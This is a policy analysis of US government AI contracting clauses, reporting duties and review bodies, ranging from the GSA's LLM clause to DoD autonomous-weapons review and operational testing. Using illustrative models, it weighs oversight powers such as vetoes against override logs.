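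The final clause covers fewer purchases than the June draft. It applies when an LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It generally does not apply to a contractor's own back-office tools. The GSA also now assigns duties to subcontractors that handle government data, rather than according to a company's role in building the model. Nvidia had asked for this change. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes an Nvidia executive as writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

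The government may run its own automated tests of the model. It may also suspend use "at any time", whereas in June it could suspend use until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. The supplier must provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A system that works through several steps, such as searching a database before it answers, must make a summary of the recorded steps available, including through an audit trail.

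These tools could help an agency supervise its own staff. An audit trail might show that an analyst had searched the location records of half a city. But the quoted sentence requires the supplier to provide the tools, not the agency to use them. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the clause as governing the delivery of AI models, not the use of AI. The article is about contractors' use, but the clause also leaves agencies' use largely ungoverned.

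The data rules make it harder for a supplier to monitor the agency. The March draft called for "eyes off" handling, under which company staff could read government prompts only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The government could see a log of each time they did. The final clause limits access by support and security providers to what the contract work requires. These limits are sensible protections for tax files and medical records, but a supplier that wanted to read flagged prompts to check for mass surveillance would have to argue that policing its usage policy was part of performing the contract.

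The March draft addressed the government's own conduct in one place. Suppliers had to give an agency, on request, the information it needed to complete an AI impact assessment required by another government memo. The government generally had to keep suppliers' confidential documents secret, so the public might not have seen the evidence behind the assessment.

### The "unbiased AI" terms

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two requirements for the LLMs that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not favour an ideology in its answers. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agencies on the President's behalf, issued memo M-26-04 to implement the order. The memo required agencies to write the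 two principles into covered LLM contracts, update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 and give users a way to report outputs that violated the principles.

The memo binds agencies, so it affects a supplier only through a contract. The GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to keep a system neutral and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If an agency ended a contract because the supplier failed to comply with the principles, the supplier would have had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs. Tillipman accepted that agencies may demand accuracy and freedom from deliberate bias. She objected that the government, which had named its policy "Preventing Woke AI", would itself judge neutrality, using tests it did not have to disclose.

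In September the GSA replaced most of this with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Suppliers can more easily price this duty and prove they met it, since they can show how they trained and tested the model. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend use of the model at any time, so a supplier could lose work over content that the clause no longer expressly forbids.

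The Department of Defense issued template language for its own contracts in October 2026. MeriTalk reports that a supplier has 15 business days to respond after the department notifies it in writing of an apparent violation. The templates make compliance a material term of the contract, so a supplier that violates the terms and does not correct the problem risks termination for default, which would hurt its chances of winning later contracts.

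If, for example, an officer asks a model for a history of a border dispute and considers the answer partisan, the department sends the supplier a written notice. The supplier then has about three weeks to defend the answer or propose a correction before any penalty. But two historians might disagree about the answer, and the department that judges the reply also employs the officer who complained. John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, called compliance with the order and the memo "mandatory" but allowed buyers to adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase, so the terms may vary considerably.

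The department may also ask suppliers for their acceptable use policies and for information about training, content moderation and safeguards. In January, Hegseth told the department to use models free of usage policy constraints. That doesn't conflict with requesting the policies, because the department can read a supplier's rules without agreeing to follow them.

OMB's general memo on buying AI, M-25-22, deals more with the market than with ideology. Tillipman cites its policy of "maximizing the use" of American AI. The GSA turned that policy into a complete ban on foreign systems in March, then dropped the ban in June. Like M-26-04, the memo instructs agencies, so a supplier faces a penalty only if its contract includes one.

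### Reporting duties compared

The table shows the main disclosure duties in the GSA's clause and the defence templates. The ordinary remedies for breach also apply unless a contract provides otherwise.

| Clause | Who must disclose what | To whom | By when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA, March draft | Contractor: every AI system used in the work | Contracting officer | 30 days after award, or earlier on request | No penalty specific to late disclosure |
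| GSA, March draft | Contractor or service provider: confirmed or suspected security incidents | The government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the contracting officer | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | No penalty specific to late disclosure |
| GSA, June draft | Contractor: incidents affecting any company that handles government data | The government | 72 hours | Termination for cause, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem |
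| GSA, final clause | Contractor: its own material violation of the clause | Contracting officer | 72 hours after it actually knows | Suspension at any time; after termination for cause, decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order |
| GSA, final clause | Contractor: incidents affecting the LLM that may affect government data | Contracting officer | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | Same |
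| GSA, final clause | Contractor: changes that materially weaken safeguards, increase bias or degrade performance | The government | 7 calendar days | Same |
| Defence templates under M-26-04 | Supplier: a response to a notice of apparently biased or untruthful output | The department | 15 business days after written notice | Breach of a material term if the supplier does not correct the problem |

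In every row the supplier reports to the government. If an agency asked a supplier to weaken a safeguard, such as a filter, the seven-day rule would require the supplier to report the change to that same agency, but not to an inspector or Congress.

### What makes a reporting duty enforceable

The March draft contained good and bad examples of the same kind of duty. One paragraph required contractors to set up "feedback mechanisms" through which officials could report operational concerns. A contractor could comply by opening a mailbox, because the paragraph set no deadline for a reply and no requirements for its content.

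Another paragraph required contractors to hand over documents when the government asked for them. A refusal would be easy to prove, but officials have to know what to ask for. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, found the same weakness in the June draft, writing that "no one requests what they do not know happened." The draft let suppliers decide which usage records counted as protected government data and did not require them to record how they had decided.

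The duty to report security incidents was much better drafted. It took its definition of an incident from a statute, so a contractor could not easily invent a narrower one. The contractor had 72 hours from the discovery of an incident to report it. If the report came on the fifth day, the contracting officer could prove the breach from the dates of discovery and reporting. The draft named the form to fill in and the people to notify. The report had to describe the data at risk, the steps taken and the timetable for a fix, as far as the contractor knew them. The contractor also had to keep its logs for at least 90 days, so an investigator could check the report against them.

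A precise deadline can still be ineffective if its trigger is vague. Under the final clause, a contractor must report its own material violation within 72 hours of "actual knowledge", according to MeriTalk. This standard is fair to a small firm that depends on a large model developer, but it also benefits a firm that avoids looking for violations. The GSA reduced the problem by requiring contractors to use best efforts to vet their subcontractors.

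Definitions can improve, though. The GSA's June text protected data that revealed "government usage context" but did not define the phrase. Tillipman proposed asking whether a record exists because the government used the system, and whether it reveals, alone or together with other records, how the government works. The final text contains a very similar definition, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A supplier can now apply that definition to particular logs, and a contracting officer can challenge the answer.

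### The same duty written for an agency

A contract could reverse the incident clause so that the agency has to report its own misuse. The contracting officer would have to notify the supplier and the agency's inspector general within 72 hours after a programme official learned that the agency had used the model for a forbidden purpose. The notice would give the date, the office and the type of use, and the agency would keep the logs for 90 days.

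If the contract required notice only of forbidden uses, the agency's lawyers could deny that a use was forbidden and conclude that there was nothing to report. It would work better to require notice of a countable event, such as the agency running the model on location records from more than 10,000 phones in the United States, whether or not anyone called the work surveillance. The notice would not stop the project or give the supplier a say in it, so it would be hard to describe as a veto. For classified work, the notice could go to a security-cleared employee and give only the category and size of the project.

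Penalising an agency that breaks the terms is the harder problem. The GSA's standard terms already cover contracts that let a supplier audit an agency's compliance with a licence. The supplier pays for the audit and may bill the agency for any discrepancy it finds. If the agency disputes the bill, it owes nothing until the dispute is over. Billing is a suitable remedy when a company finds 500 people using software licensed for 400, but it does little if the company finds a surveillance programme.

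A fixed fine for late notice might also be unenforceable. The standard terms remove any promise to pay future penalties that would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. They also rule out court orders against the government unless a statute explicitly allows them. The False Claims Act provides no remedy here because it punishes people who cheat the government out of money, not agencies that hide how they use a product.

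Congress has solved a similar problem for unpaid bills. Under the Prompt Payment Act, an agency that does not pay a proper invoice within a set number of days generally owes the contractor interest automatically, and the contractor does not have to prove that the delay caused harm. Congress could impose a similar charge when an agency misses a required notice about AI use, though it would mean little to a large department. It could instead make the agency's authority to continue the project depend on sending the notice.

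A company might negotiate a right to suspend in an other transaction agreement. Without a new statute, the supplier's best chance is a narrower version of that right. The GSA's terms leave room for one, because they forbid suspension "except as allowed by this contract". An agency could agree, in a particular order, that if it is more than a week late with a required notice, the supplier may suspend one category of use until the agency sends it.

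## The difference between recording an override and blocking a deployment

Suppose an agency notifies its inspector general that it has run a model on location records from half a million phones. The inspector general can investigate and report, but cannot order the agency to stop. A privacy board with a veto could have blocked the project before it began. A contract might call either arrangement "oversight", but the important difference is what the review body can do when an official disagrees with it.

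### Seven powers

An intelligence office might want to use purchased phone records to map who meets whom. Under the weakest form of oversight, it only has to tell a privacy board about the project. A board with advisory power can also give an opinion, which the office may ignore. Federal advisory committees in the United States work this way, and Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes their recommendations as non-binding.

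An override log relies on the board's power to have its objections recorded and its power to require written reasons from an official who goes ahead anyway. The recorded objections prove that the office had a warning. An inspector or a judge can later test the official's reasons, as Judge Lin tested the department's reasons for designating Anthropic.

With only these four powers, the board cannot prevent the office from starting the project the same afternoon. A power to delay the project by, say, thirty days would give the board time to persuade a senior official or alert a congressional committee. A power to impose conditions would let the board change the project, for instance by making the office delete the records of people it does not suspect, and a veto, the strongest power, would let the board block the project.

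This ranking is only approximate. A 30-day delay would be a minor problem for a payroll chatbot but would prevent a raid planned for Friday. Conditions that an office cannot afford to meet also block its project. Notification alone can be very useful to a senator who votes on the office's budget.

### Stated controls and operating controls

A body can have a strong power on paper and rarely be able to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In its economic model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but only does so after learning enough about the options. A boss who has not had time to learn about them approves the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, so the subordinate has real authority.

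Auditors similarly distinguish a stated control from an operating one. An article published by Mondaq starts with a stated control that appears in some form in many policies and contracts, "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review". The operating control is whatever makes the review happen, such as a trained reviewer with enough time and the authority to reject an output. Evidence that the control operated is separate from both, because a record of an approval may not show what the reviewer looked at. Under the *Federal Internal Control Standards* of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, a control is deficient if the person performing it lacks "the necessary authority or competence".

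Four things largely decide whether a stated power operates.

A veto does little for a board that hears of a project after it has started. The board could order the office to stop, but the office would keep whatever the project had already produced, such as a map. GAO tells agencies to prefer controls that prevent a problem over those that detect it, because correcting a mistake usually costs more than preventing it and the loss may be permanent. But a board that reviews a project beforehand sees only a plan, and the supplier may replace the model a month later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines real-time checks on single outputs with slower monitoring of the whole system and separate enforcement of laws and contracts.

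The board also needs information, most of which the intelligence office holds, and a veto can make that information harder to get. Aghion and Tirole show that when a boss and a subordinate want very different things, the subordinate may tell the boss less if the boss has the final say. An office that expects a veto has a reason to describe its project vaguely, but it might be more open with a board that can only advise. This is a real argument for advisory bodies, though it is weaker if the board can demand the files or refuse any proposal it doesn't understand.

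The board also needs to be independent. If the head of the department appoints its members, sets its budget and can dismiss them, they will hesitate to block a project the head favours. According to the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money*, senior British civil servants appeared to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because they thought it would harm their careers.

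Finally, someone may be able to overrule the review board. For example, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive a veto that exists only in a department directive at its next monthly meeting.

The Mondaq article breaks an operating control into eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. A clause saying that "the privacy board must approve any use of Americans' location records" specifies only a few of them, and Google's reported phrase "appropriate human oversight and control" specifies almost none. A better clause might apply to any query covering more than 10,000 phones and name the board member who decides. That member would see the query and the source of the data before the model ran, and could lock the analyst's account. The clause would also require a dated record of the decision, set out what happens if an analyst goes ahead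 without approval, and require the board to revise the rule after a failure.

### When a log deters

An override log cannot stop an official, but fear of what will happen when someone reads it may make the official back down. A simple model with invented numbers shows when that fear is strong enough.

An official gains B by going ahead despite an objection. With probability q, someone who can punish the official sees the record of the override and imposes a penalty of C. The expected penalty is qC, so the record deters the official only when qC exceeds B.

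Suppose the official gains 10 (B) by going ahead and loses 100 (C) if punished. If the probability of punishment (q) is 0.3, the expected loss is 30, which exceeds the gain, so the official backs down. In a secret programme, where few people may ever see the log, q might be 0.05. The expected loss is then 5, and the official goes ahead. The official breaks even when q is 0.1. A department could make the punishment harsher instead of raising q, but in the secret programme C would have to exceed 200, and a penalty twice as heavy may not exist if the first one already ended the official's career.

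Before anyone is punished, the reviewer has to write the objection down, and someone with power over the official has to read it, care about it and act on it. If each step has a 75% chance of happening, q is about 0.32. If each has an even chance, q falls to about 0.06 and the log stops deterring officials, even though no single step looks especially weak.

A log is also weakest against the projects leaders want most. If the secretary has promised the President a new targeting system, the official who delivers it might gain 50 instead of 10, and even a q of 0.3 would not be enough to deter an override. If the secretary is also the only person who could punish the official, q is close to zero however many people read the log.

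In practice C often depends on how the project turns out, since few people look for overrides that did no harm. This helps because an official has less to fear from overriding a bad objection than a good one. But an official who is confident that nothing will go wrong will hardly be deterred, and overconfident officials are among those a reviewer most needs to stop.

### One hundred proposals

A log that deters some overrides still lets others through, and a veto blocks some projects that should have gone ahead. To compare these mistakes, suppose there are 100 proposals to use AI, 10 of them unsafe, and the reviewer objects to 8 of the unsafe proposals and 9 of the 90 safe ones. These numbers are also invented.

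If the reviewer has a veto, all 17 objections hold. The department loses 9 safe uses, and the 2 unsafe uses that the reviewer missed go ahead. If there is only a log, and officials override 70% of objections whether or not they are sound, then on average 5.6 of the 8 unsafe uses the reviewer caught also go ahead. That brings the average to 7.6 unsafe uses that go ahead and 2.7 safe ones that are blocked.

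The deterrence model can produce that 70%. Suppose the official's gain is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the proposals, C is 100 and q is 0.3. Officials then back down when they would gain less than 30, which is the case for 30% of objections, and override the rest. In the secret programme, where q is 0.05, they override 95%, and 9.6 of the 10 unsafe uses go ahead, almost the same result as having no reviewer.

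Some real bodies without a veto do far better. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers decisions by the US drug regulator, the FDA, after votes by its expert advisers from 2010 to 2021. In 58 of the 66 cases where the advisers voted against a new drug, the FDA had still not approved it a year later, so it went against them 12% of the time. At that rate, the log in the example would let through about 3 unsafe uses, almost as few as the veto would.

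| Design | Unsafe uses that go ahead | Safe uses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 10 | 0 |
| Log, officials override 95% of objections | 9.6 | 0.45 |
| Log, officials override 70% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Log, officials override 12% | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Veto | 2 | 9 |

Bid protests, in which a company challenges a federal contract award, look even better. Mondaq's *Examining GAO's Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on Bid Protest Statistics* lists 53 protests that GAO upheld that year. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but it must tell Congress whenever an agency does not fully follow its recommendation, and it reported one refusal. According to Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), the agency in that case had announced a certification requirement but did not apply it when awarding the contract.

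An AI programme office would probably follow a review body's advice less often than the FDA or an agency that loses a bid protest. The FDA's job includes turning down unsafe drugs, so a committee's negative vote often supports a rejection it was already inclined to make. Daval and colleagues also point out that the FDA may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. An agency that loses a bid protest can usually still buy what it needs. An official who wants to deploy a model has more to lose than either by giving way.

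The FDA figures also change over time. Excluding votes that a later meeting reversed, the agency had approved 20 of the 60 drugs its advisers voted against by November 2022. The median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. New evidence may have justified many of the approvals that followed negative votes. The advisers had no formal power to delay a drug, but a negative vote often seems to have delayed one.

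### What each design costs

Whether a veto or a log is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Let U be the harm from an unsafe use and S the harm from blocking a safe one. The total harm is 2U + 9S with the veto and 7.6U + 2.7S with the log when 70% of objections are overridden. The veto is better when 5.6U is greater than 6.3S, or when an unsafe use does more than 1.125 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

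The override rate does not affect that threshold. If officials override a share r of all objections, good and bad alike, 8r more unsafe uses and 9r more safe ones go ahead under the log than under the veto. The share cancels out when the two are compared, so a higher rate makes the choice matter more but does not change which design is better.

An unsafe use of a system that selects targets could kill civilians, and that harm may be hundreds of times greater than the harm of blocking a safe use. If a tool only summarises meetings, an unsafe use might only waste an afternoon, and recording the override may well be better than blocking deployment. Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment amounts to saying that blocking a safe use does more harm than allowing an unsafe one. That may be true for some uses, such as missile defence, where blocking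 a system could also lead to deaths. It is much harder to believe for a map of Americans' friendships, which the office could usually build a month later.

The comparison also changes if officials are good at telling sound objections from unsound ones. Suppose they override all 9 objections to safe proposals but only 3 of the 8 to unsafe ones. They still override about 70% overall, but now 5 unsafe uses go ahead and the department loses no safe ones. The veto is then better only if U is more than three times S. Officials who know their mission better than the reviewer does may have this skill, which is the best reason to leave them the decision. The case for leaving it to them is also stronger if the reviewer objects to many safe proposals. If the reviewer objected to 36 safe proposals instead of 9, and officials overrode good and bad objections alike, U would have to be more than 4.5 times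 S for the veto to be better.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that a review without a veto can do harm because officials treat the paperwork as proof that they acted responsibly and change nothing, which it calls laundering. It also argues that responsibility fades as more people share it, and gives the enforceable share as α<sup>n−1</sup>/n, where n is the number of people or organisations in the chain and α is the chance that each one coordinates with the rest. With the paper's default values, six actors and an α of 0.95, only about 13% of responsibility is enforceable. The paper assumes that a veto makes this 100%. The formula states the paper's view clearly but is not evidence for it.

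Their practical proposals are more useful. They would limit a veto to triggers defined in advance, let a group decide, allow appeals and protect people from retaliation if they refuse. Narrow triggers and appeals would reduce the number of safe uses that a veto blocks, which is its main drawback in the example. Letting an office fix a rejected proposal and resubmit it would also help, because S would then be the loss from a delay instead of the loss of a project.

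Officials can also stop consulting a review body. The FDA held 50 advisory meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, although it continued to follow most of the votes. Offices will probably try harder to avoid a body that can block their projects, because a veto constrains them more than advice does. If half the proposals in the example bypassed the veto, 6 unsafe uses would go ahead instead of 2. A veto therefore needs a reliable way to trigger review, such as software that will not load a new dataset until the board has signed off.

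### Four hard cases

A board that has approved every project for five years may still be very powerful. The blog post *Rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where someone else makes the real decision, from a powerful one, where offices don't submit bad proposals because they fear refusal. Both kinds of board show zero refusals. An inspector could tell them apart by checking whether offices changed or withdrew their plans after speaking to the board, or by submitting a deliberately flawed proposal to see whether the board caught it.

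If the secretary can waive the board's veto, the board does not have the final say. But the veto still does more than a logged override, because the project stops until the secretary acts. The official who wants the project cannot override the board alone and must persuade a busy secretary to take responsibility in writing. This helps only if the secretary did not order the project.

Northern Ireland has a version of this for public spending. When a department's top civil servant objects to a spending plan, the minister can order it to go ahead by issuing a ministerial direction. That is enough in the rest of the United Kingdom, but in Northern Ireland the finance minister or the whole cabinet, known as the Executive, must normally approve the direction too. Even with this requirement, the Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 69 directions between January 2020 and October 2022, 51 of them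 because of the pandemic, compared with 26 in England. Where the second approval is required, a failure to decide has the same effect as a refusal. Three directions issued late in that period remained unapproved because the finance minister left office before deciding on them.

Ministerial directions also show how publication can influence decisions. The British government has published them since 2011 unless the subject is confidential (*Ministerial Directions*). The National Audit Office thought that the threat of a direction could prevent poor decisions. The Institute for Government (2021), a British think tank, wrote that ministers warned that they would need to issue a direction normally choose another option. It counted 19 directions in 2020, against a yearly average of fewer than three over the previous decade.

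But a log contains only the objections that someone was willing to make. The National Audit Office found that officials had not sought directions for two failures, a fire-control project that had cost £635 million when the government cancelled it and a health service computer programme that cost £11.4 billion. Someone also has to read the entries. When its report went to press, the Northern Ireland Audit Office found that no legislative committee had examined the latest 14 directions, because the Assembly was not sitting. Secret entries also go unpublished. In March 2026 the Treasury would not tell a member of Parliament whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). A log of classified AI projects would mostly consist of confidential entries, so q would be low even if the government published everything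 else.

Suppose an officer must approve every target a model proposes, and 400 arrive in an eight-hour shift. The officer can formally veto each strike but has, on average, only 72 seconds to consider it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce risk. This officer has the power to stop a strike but little chance to learn enough about the target to decide whether to use it.

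In the earlier example, if a reviewer with a veto has time to study only a quarter of the proposals and approves the rest unread, 8 unsafe uses go ahead and the department loses about 2 safe ones. This stops slightly fewer unsafe uses than the log with 70% of objections overridden, where the reviewer had no veto but read every file.

The officer's signature can also weaken other safeguards. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. If a strike goes wrong, the commander can point to the officer's approval, which lowers the cost C that might have made the commander more careful.

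A clause could set a minimum time for each review and treat any target the officer has not reviewed as refused. The operation could then proceed only as fast as the officer could review targets, so the commander would have to add reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

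## Bodies that can stop a deployment

A minimum review time helps only once a targeting system is in service. Some other rules let American officials stop a system before it enters service, and others require an agency to switch it off later. The executive branch wrote most of these rules for itself, so it can usually waive or rewrite them.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a veto over military AI is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which OpenAI's contract cites. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of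 Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before the weapon goes into operational use, it needs a second approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Any of these officials can stop the weapon by withholding approval. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering.

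At the development stage, the officials see mostly a design and plans. They must verify that the design meets the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment, and that the weapon will break off an attack or request instructions if it cannot stay within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they need evidence, including results from tests under realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat the system. They must also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon in service and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended.

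An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the approval no longer covers them. This could matter for a drone whose target-recognition model is retrained every month. The armed service that owns the drone makes the first judgment about whether the changes have added up to a different weapon, because it is responsible for submitting weapons for review. It may ask a working group of officials for advice.

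Many weapons do not need senior approval. The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It also does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects, not people. A supervised system that shot down missiles heading for an American base would normally be exempt, so the directive already allows some of the missile defence that Michael and Amodei argued about. The directive does not cover cyber weapons at all.

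Claude's work in Maven is probably outside the review as well. A weapon system that finds and ranks possible targets is semi-autonomous if an operator decides which ones to attack, and software that only produces the list may not be a weapon system. The officer with 72 seconds per target would count as the operator, and the three senior officials would not have to consider whether 72 seconds was enough. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

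The department may soon want weapons that clearly need the review. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 in anticipation of systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it. According to the new text, future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is true, its current tools would not trigger the review, but an offensive weapon of the kind the doctrine describes would.

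Nobody outside the government can say whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the department created the review, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the department declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still saying little three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

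### The urgent-need waiver and the 2026 rewrite

Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense, who outranks the under secretaries, to waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) counts this among the policy's significant loopholes. Some such power is defensible, since an enemy could introduce a new drone faster than three officials can finish a review. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, also defends the exemptions, arguing that existing procedures are enough for defensive systems that have been around for decades.

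The drafting of the waiver is harder to defend, because the directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. Congress has required reports to its defence committees on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators may know how often the deputy secretary has used the waiver, but there is no count in the public record.

President Trump attached much stricter conditions to a different waiver. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. An agency that needs to keep such a supplier can make an exception for up to a year, and its head must personally report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. On paper, the formal requirements for keeping a disfavoured company's software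 are stricter than those for fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review.

The same memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. No revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders, although the department may have issued an update without announcing it. A revision could change what OpenAI's contract means, because the contract's weapons clause depends partly on department policy.

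In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a hurried revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The legal review of new weapons

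Every new weapon, autonomous or not, needs a legal review. Military lawyers ask whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, for instance because a treaty bans it, nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or it causes needless suffering. Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services and defence agencies responsible for the legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The review must cover modifications as well as purchases and address domestic and international law. The department's general counsel takes part when the weapon also needs senior approval, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as a review on top of the standard one.

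The legal review covers more weapons than the senior review because it includes semi-autonomous ones. It is also harder to avoid, because the service has a separate duty to get it done even when an urgent-need waiver means senior officials no longer have to confirm that it is finished.

The lawyers examine the weapon and its expected use. They might approve a drone that recognises tanks without knowing that a commander will later send it over a crowded city, where a different lawyer would have to advise on the strike. Software that proposes targets may not get a weapons review if the department does not classify it as part of a weapon. The review would not cover a model that maps Americans' friendships from phone records, because such a model is not a weapon under any definition.

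A finding that a weapon is illegal is close to a veto, since an official who bought it anyway would knowingly break the rules. But the lawyers who make it work inside the department, and a more senior lawyer can disagree. Federal law forbids officials to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top uniformed lawyers, but it does not guarantee those lawyers their jobs. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks.

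### The operational test office

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures that included the M16 rifle in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, in the version that took effect in 2022, sets out the Director's powers. Nobody may begin operational testing of a major weapons programme until the Director approves the test plan in writing. After the tests, the Director reports on whether they were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Defense Department may not make a final decision to move beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches of a weapon, until the Director has submitted the report and the defence committees in Congress have received it.

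The Director can therefore veto the test plan but not the weapon. If the report concludes that a missile does not work, the department can still order thousands of them once Congress has received the report. The department can also put a weapon into operational use before the report is finished, in which case the Director must finish it as soon as practicable. The secretary may attach comments to the report but cannot alter it before it reaches Congress. The law gives Congress a chance to act, most obviously by refusing to fund the weapon.

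Few purchases of AI models would trigger this rule, because major programmes are the department's most expensive weapons and the AI agreements of July 2025 were far smaller. The office can oversee smaller programmes too, and Directive 3000.09 gives it a role in setting test standards for autonomous weapons. That work depends heavily on having enough staff.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended the office's contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

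Published figures for the office's earlier workforce differ. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. GAO counted 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By GAO's count, the office lost 76% of its civilian positions.

The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because a support contract had stopped. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the programmes still on its list, which had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or been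 cancelled, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years, so ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain all of it either.

The rules for newer weapons are looser. The department's "middle tier" is a faster purchasing route for prototypes and rapid fielding. By February 2026, only 15 of its roughly 110 programmes were on the office's list. Staff told GAO they feared the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

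"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in a speech. He meant that waiting for a weapon endangers troops more than buying it too hastily. Former officials interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The services still test their own weapons, but they also want those weapons, and Congress created an independent office because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own work.

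In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), members of both armed services committees objected that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts. They also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by 31 July 2026. Hegseth removed most of the people who carry out the law on test reports without having to waive the law itself.

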